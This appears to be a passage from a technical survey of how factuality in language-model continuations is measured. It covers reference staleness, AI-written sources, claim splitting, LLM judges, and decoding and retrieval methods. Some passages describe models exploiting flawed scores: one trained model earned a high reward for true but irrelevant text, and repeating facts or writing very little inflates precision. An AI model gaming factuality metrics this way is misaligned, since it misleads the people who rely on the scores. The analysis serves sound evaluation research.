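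Researchers often freeze a copy of Wikipedia so that everyone checks against the same text, but the copy becomes outdated. Suppose a researcher uses the copy from 1 November 2024 and has two models continue a prefix saying that the boxer George Foreman was born in Texas and twice became world heavyweight champion. Only one of the models has recent training data. Foreman died on 21 March 2025, so the copy doesn't mention his death.

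| Continuation | True? | Named-entity error, 2024 article | Likely verdict, 2024 article | Likely verdict, updated article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreman died on 21 March 2025. | Yes | 50% | Neutral or contradicted | Supported |
| Foreman is still alive. | No | 0% | Supported or neutral | Contradicted |

The true continuation contains two named entities, Foreman and the date, while the false one contains only his name. The old article cannot contain the date. On both FactualityPrompts scores, the model with newer knowledge would therefore do no better than the outdated one, and probably worse. Pęzik and colleagues describe a related error in their own grading. A model asked when Foreman died may reply that he is still alive, and the grader may accept this as plausible.

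Using the latest version of the article would correct this verdict, but the same continuation could then receive different scores in different months. It is better to record the date of the copy and leave out facts that are likely to change. Zhang and colleagues, for example, instruct the model that writes their questions to avoid answers that could change over time.

Even an up-to-date source may not include every correct fact a model states. One article in UHGEval reports how much solar power capacity China added in 2014. If a model continues the article with Germany's correct figure for the same year, its keyword precision falls unless the article also includes that number.

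News reports are also a problem because they can be revised. The first report of an accident may give a death toll that later versions raise, so a model that gives the final toll would contradict the early version. Archived copies keep the text stable, but they can preserve an early mistake. Old stories also sometimes reappear in altered form. Russell and colleagues found a reporter who had apparently republished earlier work after rewriting it with the help of AI.

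### Machine-written text in the sources

Wikipedia had machine-written articles before chatbots existed. Its first bot wrote articles from US census data, according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), and programs have generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. These articles may be accurate if their data is, but many follow the same template. A model can learn the template and continue it fluently without knowing the figures.

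Text from language models was still rare in English Wikipedia at the start of 2025. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimated its influence from the frequency of words that these models favour, such as "crucial" and "additionally". The estimate was about 1% in some subject categories, but it varied with the choice of words.

Even a small share of AI-written text can do damage if it is unreliable. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, reports that an AI detector flagged 178 of 3,078 articles. More than two thirds of the flagged articles failed verification because they contained plausible sentences citing real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the information. Some of these sentences may still be true. In an update six months later, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), Wiki Education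 stresses that it uses the detector to decide which texts need a closer look, not as proof of who wrote them.

The sources that Wikipedia cites can also be machine-written. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contains more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites that the online magazine Next had identified as largely AI-generated. A researcher who follows such a reference to confirm a fact may find only another model's output.

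Estimates of the share of AI-generated text are higher for newspapers than for Wikipedia. In the articles that Russell and colleagues collected in the summer of 2025, a detector classified 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as partly so. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the detector. They also checked by hand 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written, and found hallucinated claims, such as invented quotations and wrong dates, in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second.

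If these samples are typical, about 2% of all the articles are AI-generated and contain a hallucinated claim, and 4% to 5% are human-written and contain one. Removing the AI-generated articles would therefore eliminate only about a third of the articles with hallucinated claims, not counting articles of mixed authorship.

The open web is a riskier source of evidence. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. Search results may contain even more. In *RAG Collapse* (2026), a detector classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. The two studies used different detection methods, so their figures are hard to compare directly,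 and AI-edited text is not necessarily false. But several pages that repeat a claim may all have copied it from a model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Machine-written text can distort scores even when it is accurate. Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing the human translations in a benchmark built from Wikipedia sentences with translations by GPT-4o-mini. For French, a Helsinki-NLP model had scored higher than Facebook's NLLB on overlap in wording with the human translations (88.39 to 87.04), but NLLB led when the machine translations were the reference (96.75 to 89.40). Continuation tests that reward overlap, such as KoLA, could be distorted in the same way, because a model may write more like the machine that produced the reference.

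These trends make recent news less convenient than it was for FACTOR. Using articles published after every model's training cutoff limits recall, but these articles are also the most likely to contain machine-written errors. UHGEval's articles, from 2015 to 2017, are less likely to contain such errors, but models are more likely to have been trained on them. Large newspapers are a partial solution, since Russell and colleagues found signs of AI use in only 1.7% of articles from papers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% from smaller ones. But relying on large papers would leave out many of the local events that models have the least information about.

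## Judging long continuations

Even with an accurate, up-to-date reference source, evaluators must decide how to score a passage that is partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some pieces but not others.

A single label for the whole passage hides such differences. Min and colleagues describe two biographies, one with support for 66.7% of its facts and the other for 10%. Both fail if a text passes only when every fact in it has support. This rule is also harsher on longer texts. If each claim has a 0.95 probability of being true, independently of the others, a passage with ten claims is entirely true 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and one with 35 claims, about as many as a ChatGPT biography contained, only 17% of the time.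 An extra label for partial support doesn't solve the problem, because annotators may disagree about what counts as partial.

### From a passage to a list of claims

Researchers therefore usually split a long text into atomic claims and report factual precision, the share of those claims that are supported. FActScore does this for biographies. SAFE (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to other subjects by searching the web. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapts it to text that mixes facts with opinions, advice or fiction. In one of its test sets, models continue paragraphs from 20 recent non-fiction books.

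| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract claims | Everything, one piece of information per claim | Almost the same instructions as FActScore | Only verifiable events and states, with their dates, places and other details |
| Make each claim clear on its own | No separate step | A model rewrites vague references | The extracting model sees up to three sentences before and one after |
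| Find evidence | Five passages from Wikipedia | Google search | Up to ten Google results |
| Decide support | Supported or not | Supported or not, after a relevance check | Supported or not |
| Combine the verdicts | Precision | Precision and recall | Precision and recall |

Suppose a model continues the article about Donne with "He became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1987 and was widely admired." FActScore's method could split this into four claims: he became Chief Justice of Nauru, he became Chief Justice of Tuvalu, he took office in 1987, and he was widely admired. If the evidence supports only the first two claims, the precision is 50%. VeriScore would probably skip "widely admired" as an opinion and keep the rest as one claim. Because the year is wrong, that claim fails and the precision is 0%.

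Pronouns are a separate problem, because nobody can check "He became Chief Justice of Nauru" without knowing who "he" is, and in a continuation test the name may appear only in the prefix. Song and colleagues found that FActScore leaves such pronouns in place. For example, it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. SAFE rewrites these claims in an extra step, which adds time and cost. With GPT-4, SAFE took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another. VeriScore instead gives the extracting model the neighbouring sentences, along with the question if there was one. In a continuation test, the model would also need the prefix.

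Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts. The annotators preferred VeriScore's list 93% of the time. However, the researchers had told them to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, and had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. That check might have removed some of the claims the annotators disliked.

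### What the original FActScore study found

Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia articles. InstructGPT drafted a list of the claims in each biography, annotators corrected the lists, and other annotators labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. When two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. Checking one biography cost about $4.

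The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. Irrelevant claims lower these scores. The published shares imply that about 16% of the claims in PerplexityAI's biographies were irrelevant, and its score is 71.5% only if the total includes them. Without them it would be about 85%.

All three systems were less accurate later in a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that the facts that come early, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in a model's training data, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. A test with short continuations may therefore overestimate a model's accuracy in longer text.

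In the automatic version of FActScore, one language model extracts the claims and another reads the Wikipedia passages and answers "True or False?" for each claim. Min and colleagues report an error of less than two percentage points. According to *OpenFActScore*, this error is the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, so wrongly accepted claims can cancel out wrongly rejected ones.

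The result also depends on which models do the checking. A set of GPT-4 biographies scored 73.1% and 59.9% with Min and colleagues' two automatic checkers, so at least one checker must be off by more than two points for GPT-4. The same biographies scored 50.1% with the open models in *OpenFActScore*. Across ten systems, the open version's scores correlated at over 0.99 with those of each original checker. Different checkers can therefore rank systems in nearly the same order while giving each system very different accuracy scores.

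### How neutral claims change the score

Suppose a continuation contains ten claims. The evidence supports six, contradicts one and is neutral on three. The precision depends on how the test counts the neutral claims.

| Treatment of neutral claims | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 6 ÷ 7 | 86% |
| Count them as acceptable | 9 ÷ 10 | 90% |

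FActScore and VeriScore count neutral claims as failures, but Muhlgay and colleagues left neutral texts out when they calculated the share of true statements in free writing.

The choice matters even more with real data. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left about 42% undecided. These verdicts would score 55%, 95% or 97% under the three rules. Song and colleagues merged the contradicted claims with the undecided ones because contradictions were so rare. A VeriScore precision of 55% therefore means that the search results supported 55% of the claims, and gives little indication of how many of the rest were false.

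A claim can be neutral because the model invented it, the search missed the right page, or the claim is too vague. One claim in the study mentioned a systematic review of nicotine research without saying which one.

Missing evidence is sometimes a good reason to reject a claim. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Wikipedia did not mention another seven, though the researchers thought it should have if they were true. For example, PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* among the actor Julia Faye's notable films, but her article doesn't mention the film and the film's article doesn't mention her. The omission is weaker evidence against another of the seven, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, because a biography could easily leave that out.

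A separate label for neutral claims keeps them distinct from supported and contradicted ones. In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) label neutral claims "undecidable" and report that their method's judgments correlate more strongly with human evaluations than those of existing methods. If a study publishes the shares of supported, contradicted and neutral claims, readers can calculate the score under any rule for counting neutral claims.

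### Recall at a budget of K claims

Precision alone rewards a model for writing very little. A continuation that says only "Donne was a judge" has a precision of 100%. SAFE and VeriScore therefore also measure recall, against a budget of K supported claims:

recall = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 100%

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the ten-claim example, precision is 60% if neutral claims count as failures. With K = 20, recall is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%, and F1@K is 40%. With K = 5, recall reaches its maximum of 100% and F1@K rises to 75%. This kind of recall measures only how many supported claims a text contains, so a trivial fact counts as much as an important one.

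A cautious model can score well or poorly on F1@K depending on the choice of K. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the results of the SAFE study, which set K according to the lengths people prefer. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 66.4 when K was 178.

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the models' responses. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, describes K as the median number of *supported* claims, which would usually be lower. Under either definition, a model's score can change when researchers add another model to the comparison.

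A continuation test also needs a K that fits its length limit. InstructGPT's biographies averaged 111 words and 26 claims in the FActScore study. Almost no continuation of 150 tokens could reach a K of 64, however accurate it was.

### Lost details and repeated facts

Splitting a sentence too finely can remove details that make it true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. One existing method extracts the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million, without the date or the exclusion. VeriScore keeps all three details together, but a wrong year makes the whole claim fail.

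TriQua stores the population as the main fact and attaches the date and the exclusion as separate details. The checker receives all three together but marks each one individually. If only the date is wrong, two of the three parts are correct and the sentence scores 67%.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study. With the largest Qwen model as the checker, the correlation with human scores was 0.89 for TriQua and 0.88 for VeriScore. TriQua's scores were off by 8.2 percentage points on average and VeriScore's by 9.0. TriQua also had the smaller average error with four other checkers, but its advantage was always less than one point. Part of that advantage may come from the annotators dividing the text into single facts, which resemble TriQua's parts more than VeriScore's longer claims.

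Repeated facts distort the score in a different way, and recall does not correct for them. If the model in the ten-claim example stated each of its six supported claims three times, it would add no new information but would have 18 supported claims out of 22. Its precision would be 82% and its recall 90%, raising its F1@20 from 40% to 86%.

The splitting step can create repetition too. SAFE split a single description into separate claims that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. If the description is accurate, it earns four points instead of one.

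TriQua counts identical parts only once, and Liu and colleagues found that its scores agreed less well with the human ones without this step. Matching identical parts will miss many paraphrases, however. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, uses an entailment model to group claims when one implies another, and then calculates how evenly the claims are spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

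P(group) is the share of claims in a group. Four unrelated claims have an entropy of 1.39. If three of the four have the same meaning, the entropy falls to 0.56. Two other measures check whether the list covers the whole original text and whether the text supports every claim on the list. The last check matters because a model may correct a wrong birth date while extracting the claim, which would hide the error.

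Huang's entailment model was right on 99.1% of its own test examples, which a language model had generated by the same process as the training examples. On MultiNLI, a standard entailment dataset, it was right on only 72.0%, while the best ordinary model scored 94.0%. The 99.1% score is therefore weak evidence that the measures would match human judgments of ordinary text.

### Testing the scores on five training methods

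Some developers use claim scores as training rewards, so a flaw in the score can affect how a model learns to write. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues retested five training methods (FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH) in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, and none fully reproduced its published results.

They then applied all five methods to the same chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results with the original model. The tests were 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA, all of TruthfulQA, about 490 requests for biographies, and about 250 fact-seeking instructions from Alpaca-Fact. GPT-4o graded the short answers and VeriScore the long ones.

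None of the methods was significantly better than the starting model overall. Only two gains were significant, both on biographies after an extra filter had removed irrelevant claims. FAITH raised precision from 28.3% to 37.2%, but its answers were extremely short, averaging 0.4 supported claims, and its F1@20 was the lowest of all. FactGRPO raised F1@20 from 0.325 to 0.342, but that gain was no longer significant when the researchers increased K from 20 to 23. On TruthfulQA, FAITH lost about 25 points and FactGRPO about 18.

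These results don't rule out larger gains from the original training procedures. Amatya and colleagues trained with each method only once in the shared setting, often with a smaller budget than its developers had used. They ran FactGRPO for about a tenth of the published number of training steps.

The study gives stronger evidence about the scores themselves, because the researchers could change one part of the scoring without changing the responses.

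| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact, for methods that write long responses |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points for methods that write long responses, and their ranking changes |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 on biographies | The starting model's F1@K falls from 0.442 to 0.331 |
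| Leave out responses with no claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10.1% to 78.1% |
| Repeat the scoring | Fewer than half of the responses give the same list of claims |

Irrelevant claims matter because a model can be rewarded for true statements about the wrong subject. When the researchers asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 out of a maximum of 1 on the factual part of the training reward. For each model that wrote long answers, including the starting model, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims.

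The relevance filter also made mistakes. Two researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The true effect of irrelevant claims may therefore be little more than half as large as the table suggests. Relevance is also harder to define for a continuation than for an answer, because an article about a garden designer could reasonably discuss garden design.

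The same two annotators checked VeriScore's verdicts against the search results. VeriScore matched their shared verdict on 84% of the claims, while the annotators agreed with each other on 78%. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The starting model's measured precision on biographies was 35.1%, but if the same error rates applied to all its claims, the search results would support about 57% of them.

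*FactAlign* (2024) reports that replacing Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE made very little difference, which seems to conflict with the 20-point drop with Wikipedia. The two versions had a correlation of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones, but a high correlation can occur even with a large drop if it affects all responses similarly. The *FactAlign* experiment also searched Wikipedia for evidence on 38 general topics, whereas Amatya and colleagues used only the article about each person. Those articles supported just two fifths of the claims that the web supported. A continuation test that uses a single article as its reference source has the same limitation.

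### One judge for the whole continuation

Splitting and searching take many steps, and each can introduce errors. A simpler method is to give a language model the whole continuation and ask for a single verdict. Tan and colleagues do this with their three labels (no, possible or definite hallucination), scored 1, 0.5 and 0. Their judge receives the prefix, the human continuation and the model's continuation, and writes out its reasoning before choosing a label.

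The judge may also use its own knowledge, so it can accept a true statement that the article leaves out. Unusual or off-topic content is acceptable if it is plausible. Small invented details count as possible hallucinations unless they contradict the human continuation or known facts.

Having a judge label each continuation avoids penalising a true one for taking a different direction from the original. However, the judge may be wrong about the facts or share the writer's misconceptions. Because each continuation gets a single label, one with only a wrong year can also receive the same 0 as one in which everything is false.

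Tan and colleagues compared three judges on 200 passages from SlimPajama, a collection of training text. They wrote nine versions of the instructions, five of which included the human continuation as a reference. The table shows how often each judge reported a definite hallucination.

| Text and instructions | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's text, strictest version with reference | 94.4% | 93.4% | 81.6% |
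| Model's text, chosen version with reference | 62.5% | 54.8% | 24.7% |
| Model's text, most lenient version with reference | 44.2% | 43.4% | 15.5% |
| Model's text, most lenient version without reference | 43.4% | 53.0% | 9.5% |
| Human text, most lenient version without reference | 2.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, changing the instructions alone reduced the share of definite hallucinations from 94.4% to 44.2%. Scores also varied by judge under the chosen instructions, where the labels gave an average of about 0.28 with GPT-4o or GPT-OSS-120B and 0.48 with Llama. A score from this method is therefore meaningful only when reported with the judge and the exact instructions.

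GPT-OSS-120B also reported definite hallucinations in 21.0% of the human continuations when it had no reference. Some of these texts may contain real errors, but GPT-4o found definite hallucinations in only 2.0% of them, so many of GPT-OSS-120B's reports were probably false alarms.

Tan and colleagues concluded from their own reading that GPT-4o was the best judge and that a reference improved the verdicts. They treated GPT-4o's labels as correct and compared the other two judges with them, but do not report how often any judge agreed with human labels. With a reference, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with GPT-4o 73.2% of the time on average, and Llama agreed 54.8% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore chose GPT-OSS-120B, but its agreement with GPT-4o does not show how accurate either model is.

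### When splitting helps a judge

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared the two approaches more directly. Four judges received a question, a reference answer and a second answer, which they had to label as supported, partially supported or unsupported. In one condition they first split the second answer into claims, and in the other they assessed it as a whole. Both conditions used a single request and no web search.

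Whether it was better to split an answer into claims or judge it whole depended on the kind of error. In questions from TruthfulQA, the wrong answers were mostly common misconceptions that contradicted the reference. Judges that split the answer were right 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 93% to 97% for judges that assessed it whole. In ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the faulty answers gave only half of the correct information, and a list of an answer's claims does not show what the answer leaves out. Here splitting was less accurate, at 55% to 78%, compared with 70% to 85% for whole-answer judging.

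Splitting the *reference* into claims and checking the answer for each one raised accuracy on ASQA to between 87% and 98%. This method would work poorly for a continuation test, because a continuation can be true without containing the same facts as the original.

Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand, using a standard closer to factual correctness than to completeness. Judges that split the answer matched these labels on 54 or 55 of the 60, judges that assessed it whole on 52 or 53, and judges that split the reference on 50 to 52. One would expect this order if omissions no longer count as errors. But splitting the answer beat judging it whole by only one or two answers, and no second annotator checked the labels.

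A compromise is to split only the sentences that seem to need it. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) draw a graph for each sentence, with people, places, dates and other items as points and the stated facts as links between them. If all the points are connected and no two are more than three links apart, a language model judges the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks each link, with the full sentence as context, and searches again for evidence on any links it could not decide.

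In tests with five groups of checking models, this method had the best average score. The correct labels came from an existing dataset in which people had extracted and judged individual claims. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to match those claims to 5,020 sentences. Two annotators agreed with 97.4% and 95.2% of a sample of the matches, but they checked only whether the claims belonged to the right sentences, not whether the factual verdicts were correct. The method also gives each sentence a single verdict, so a sentence with one wrong date is still judged false even if the rest is correct.

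## Experiments that change decoding, retrieval or training

A checker that makes mistakes can still be useful for comparing two versions of a system. In a controlled comparison, both versions continue the same prefixes, the same checker scores them, and only one part of the system differs. Suppose the checker rejects a fifth of all true claims and never accepts a false one. If 50% of one version's claims are true and 60% of the other's, the checker will report 40% and 48%, which are both too low but in the right order.

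This reasoning fails if the change also affects how often the checker makes mistakes. A model that repeats one supported sentence can improve its FactualityPrompts scores without adding any new facts. Researchers therefore need to measure variety and repetition as well as accuracy.

### Less randomness late in a sentence

Nucleus sampling gave Lee and colleagues more varied text than greedy decoding, but with more factual errors. They suspected that random choices do most harm late in a sentence. The opening "Samuel Witwer's father is" commits a model to nothing false, but the ending their largest model chose, "a Lutheran minister", made the sentence untrue. Their alternative, *factual-nucleus sampling*, lowers the nucleus threshold as the sentence goes on:

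p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, p the starting threshold, λ the rate of decay and ω the minimum threshold. After each full stop, t resets to 1.

With p = 0.9 and λ = 0.9, the decaying term is 0.9 to the power of t. It is 0.81 for the second token, 0.314 for the eleventh and 0.282 for the twelfth. If ω is 0.3, the threshold reaches that floor at the twelfth token and stays there until the sentence ends.

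The method gives little protection to facts near the start of a sentence. In the invented example from the start, a model gave 1985 a probability of 0.50, 1986 0.30 and 1987 0.15, and ordinary nucleus sampling wrote a false year in 47% of draws. If every word and comma is one token, the year is the fifteenth token of the Donne sentence. The threshold there is 0.3, which 1985 reaches alone, so the model always writes the true year. In a short sentence such as "He retired in 1985", the year is the fourth token and the threshold is still 0.656. With the same probabilities, the model can still choose 1986, and does so 37.5% of the time.

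Lee and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The results below are for true prefixes. Repetition is the share of continuations that end in a repeating string. Diversity is the number of different four-word sequences in ten continuations of the same prefix, relative to their length.

| Decoding | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity | Repetition |
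|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Decay only, λ = 0.9 | 41.1% | 10.8% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| Decay and reset | 41.5% | 10.3% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |

Decay alone removed most of the extra errors, but the text was still almost as repetitive as with greedy decoding. Resetting the threshold at each sentence cut repetition by two thirds and barely reduced accuracy. The full method, with a floor of 0.3, produced slightly more errors than greedy decoding and about a fifth as much repetition. Raising the floor increases both variety and errors, so the best setting depends on what the text is for.

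Greedy decoding produces the same continuation all ten times, so its diversity, which is measured across the ten, could not be much above 0.1 even if each text were perfectly varied. This explains part of the elevenfold gain in diversity that Lee and colleagues report over greedy decoding. The drop in repetition is more informative because repetition is measured within each text.

### DoLa's contrast between layers

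Factual-nucleus sampling limits which tokens the model can draw but leaves their probabilities in the same order. DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) changes that order, so researchers can also test it with FACTOR.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and applying its final output step to any layer gives a prediction of the next token. Chuang and colleagues did this with LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers. When the next token was a function word such as "was" or "the", the prediction hardly changed after the middle layers. When it was part of a name or a date, such as the year of Wole Soyinka's Nobel Prize, the prediction kept changing until almost the last layer. They inferred that the upper layers add factual knowledge, and that subtracting an earlier layer's prediction from the final one should emphasize that knowledge.

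At each token, DoLa picks the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. It then scores each candidate token x:

score(x) = log(final probability of x ÷ early probability of x)

Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability can compete. Suppose a model is completing a sentence about the capital of Washington State, with these invented probabilities:

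| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | Competes |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 | Wins |
| Tacoma | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | Excluded, below 0.045 |

Greedy decoding would write Seattle, but DoLa writes Olympia, the right answer, because Olympia's probability rose between the layers. Without the cut-off, DoLa would pick Tacoma, whose probabilities in the two layers are tiny but have the highest ratio.

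DoLa raised the FACTOR scores of all four LLaMA models that Chuang and colleagues tested, on both Wikipedia and news. The gain on Wikipedia was 3.6 points for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, 0.8 for the model with 33 billion and 0.2 for the model with 65 billion. The gain on news was 3.7 points for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest.

The contrast between layers may not explain all of this. When scoring FACTOR, Chuang and colleagues give an excluded token a score of −1,000. Ordinary differences between layers are tiny by comparison, so the completion with fewer excluded tokens will usually score higher. Sentences in real articles often contain a word to which a model gives a much lower probability than its top choice. Running FACTOR with the cut-off but without the contrast would show how much each contributes.

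The choice of layer also seems to matter less than the method's description suggests. Sakai and colleagues found that in LLaMA-7B, DoLa mostly selected the shallowest layers available to it. For FACTOR, the available layers began at layer 0, the word embeddings, where the network has not yet processed any context. *PruneCD* (2025) reports a similar pattern and argues that the contrast with such an early layer is too weak to correct errors. It proposes removing a few layers and running the rest of the network, which gives a worse but still informative prediction to subtract.

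### Later results with DoLa and its successors

Several newer methods also use differences between layers. Sakai and colleagues kept DoLa's formula but chose the early layer by its attention pattern, the weight it gives each earlier token. One version picks the layer whose pattern differs most from the final layer's.

In *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead followed each candidate token separately. Their method, END, favours tokens whose probability rises sharply in the upper layers. Li and colleagues started from the premise that hallucinations arise in deep layers, which is nearly the opposite of DoLa's. Their method, DeLask, finds layers that reverse the previous layer's change to the prediction and blends each with the layer before it.

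The table compares ordinary scoring with DoLa and with each group's own method. For Sakai and colleagues, it shows the version described above.

| Model | Tested by | Wikipedia: ordinary | DoLa | New method | News: ordinary | DoLa | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Sakai and colleagues | 72.1% | 70.4% | 70.9% | 62.8% | 63.5% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Sakai and colleagues | 60.6% | 64.6% | 64.5% | 75.9% | 75.9% | 75.3% |
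| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Sakai and colleagues | 63.9% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 75.6% | 75.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Sakai and colleagues | 52.4% | 40.4% | 40.0% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 44.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | Wu and colleagues | 57.0% | 56.6% | 57.2% | 64.7% | 61.7% | 65.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Li and colleagues | 57.8% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 67.5% | 65.1% | 68.6% |

Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa raised the Wikipedia scores of eight of the ten models they tested. The exceptions were LLaMA-65B, for which Chuang and colleagues had reported a tiny gain, and Gemma-2-2B. DoLa's contrast seems to break Gemma-2-2B's probabilities altogether, since it also reduced one of the model's TruthfulQA scores from 42.6% to 3.0%.

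DoLa raised the Wikipedia score of LLaMA-3.1-8B by 3.5 points in one study but lowered the score of the closely related LLaMA-3-8B by 3.3 points in another. Sakai and colleagues selected the range of layers by validation, while Li and colleagues used the default settings of an evaluation program. Such differences in set-up may affect scores as much as the method itself.

The gains from END and DeLask are small. END's largest gain was 1.7 points on the expert answers, or four items out of 236. DoLa lost 17 points on the same items. *LayerCake* (2025), another method that contrasts layers, also uses this small dataset. DeLask's gain on Wikipedia with LLaMA-3-8B was about 28 items out of 2,994. A table of totals doesn't show whether DeLask corrected 28 items and spoiled none, which would be strong evidence of an improvement, or corrected 428 and spoiled 400, a difference that chance could easily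 explain.

Wu and colleagues offer two reasons for the limited gains. These methods can only bring out what a model has already learned, and FACTOR may require knowledge the model lacks. FACTOR's long sentences also contain many tokens that carry no fact, and the adjustment affects those too.

It is also uncertain whether a better ranking leads to more accurate writing. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had three chat models write biographies and scored the biographies with FActScore. They tested DoLa, END and two other layer-based methods, SLED and ActLCD. Only three of the twelve combinations of method and model scored higher than the model's ordinary decoding, and the largest gain was 2.2 points. END reduced Mistral's score from 47.0 to 21.6.

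Their own method, DESCAPE, estimates how strongly each candidate token depends on a particular span of layers and penalises unusually high values. It raised Llama-3.1's score from 47.1 to 67.2, but Mistral's by only 0.9 points and Qwen2.5's by 0.1. DESCAPE uses beam search, which develops several partial texts in parallel and chooses among them. Beam search alone did slightly better than DESCAPE on both Mistral and Qwen2.5. The gain on Llama is large, but factual precision can rise when a model writes fewer claims, so judging the gain also requires knowing the number of claims in each biography.

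### Adding retrieved documents

A search engine can supply facts that the model never learned, which none of these decoding methods can do. Muhlgay and colleagues used FACTOR to test whether retrieved documents help a model prefer the true completion.

Their set-up requires no extra training. A search program called BM25 ranks Wikipedia texts by the words they share with the last 32 tokens of the text so far, giving more weight to rare words. The retrieved document goes at the start of the model's input, and the model assigns log-probabilities to the next eight tokens. The program then searches again with the latest 32 tokens.

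If the first search happens just before the Donne sentence, its query contains only words from the prefix, so all four completions receive the same document. The second search comes after eight tokens, which end with "he became Chief" in the original and "he declined the" in the copy with the false verb. These two queries differ slightly, so the documents may differ too. A copy with a false year at the end would still receive the same documents as the original, because its first eight tokens are the same.

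Muhlgay and colleagues removed the tested articles from the search index. Otherwise BM25 would often return the article that the prefix came from, and the model could copy the original completion word for word. With those articles gone, the model has to use a different text, such as an article on Nauru's courts that mentions Donne's appointment.

Retrieval consistently improved the FACTOR scores. Earlier researchers had mostly judged retrieval by perplexity. If a document made all four completions equally easier to predict, perplexity would improve but the FACTOR score would not change. The gains therefore show that retrieved text helped models predict the true completion more than the altered ones. They also suggest that models do not choose by style alone, since a document about Nauru has little bearing on whether a sentence reads like an edited copy.

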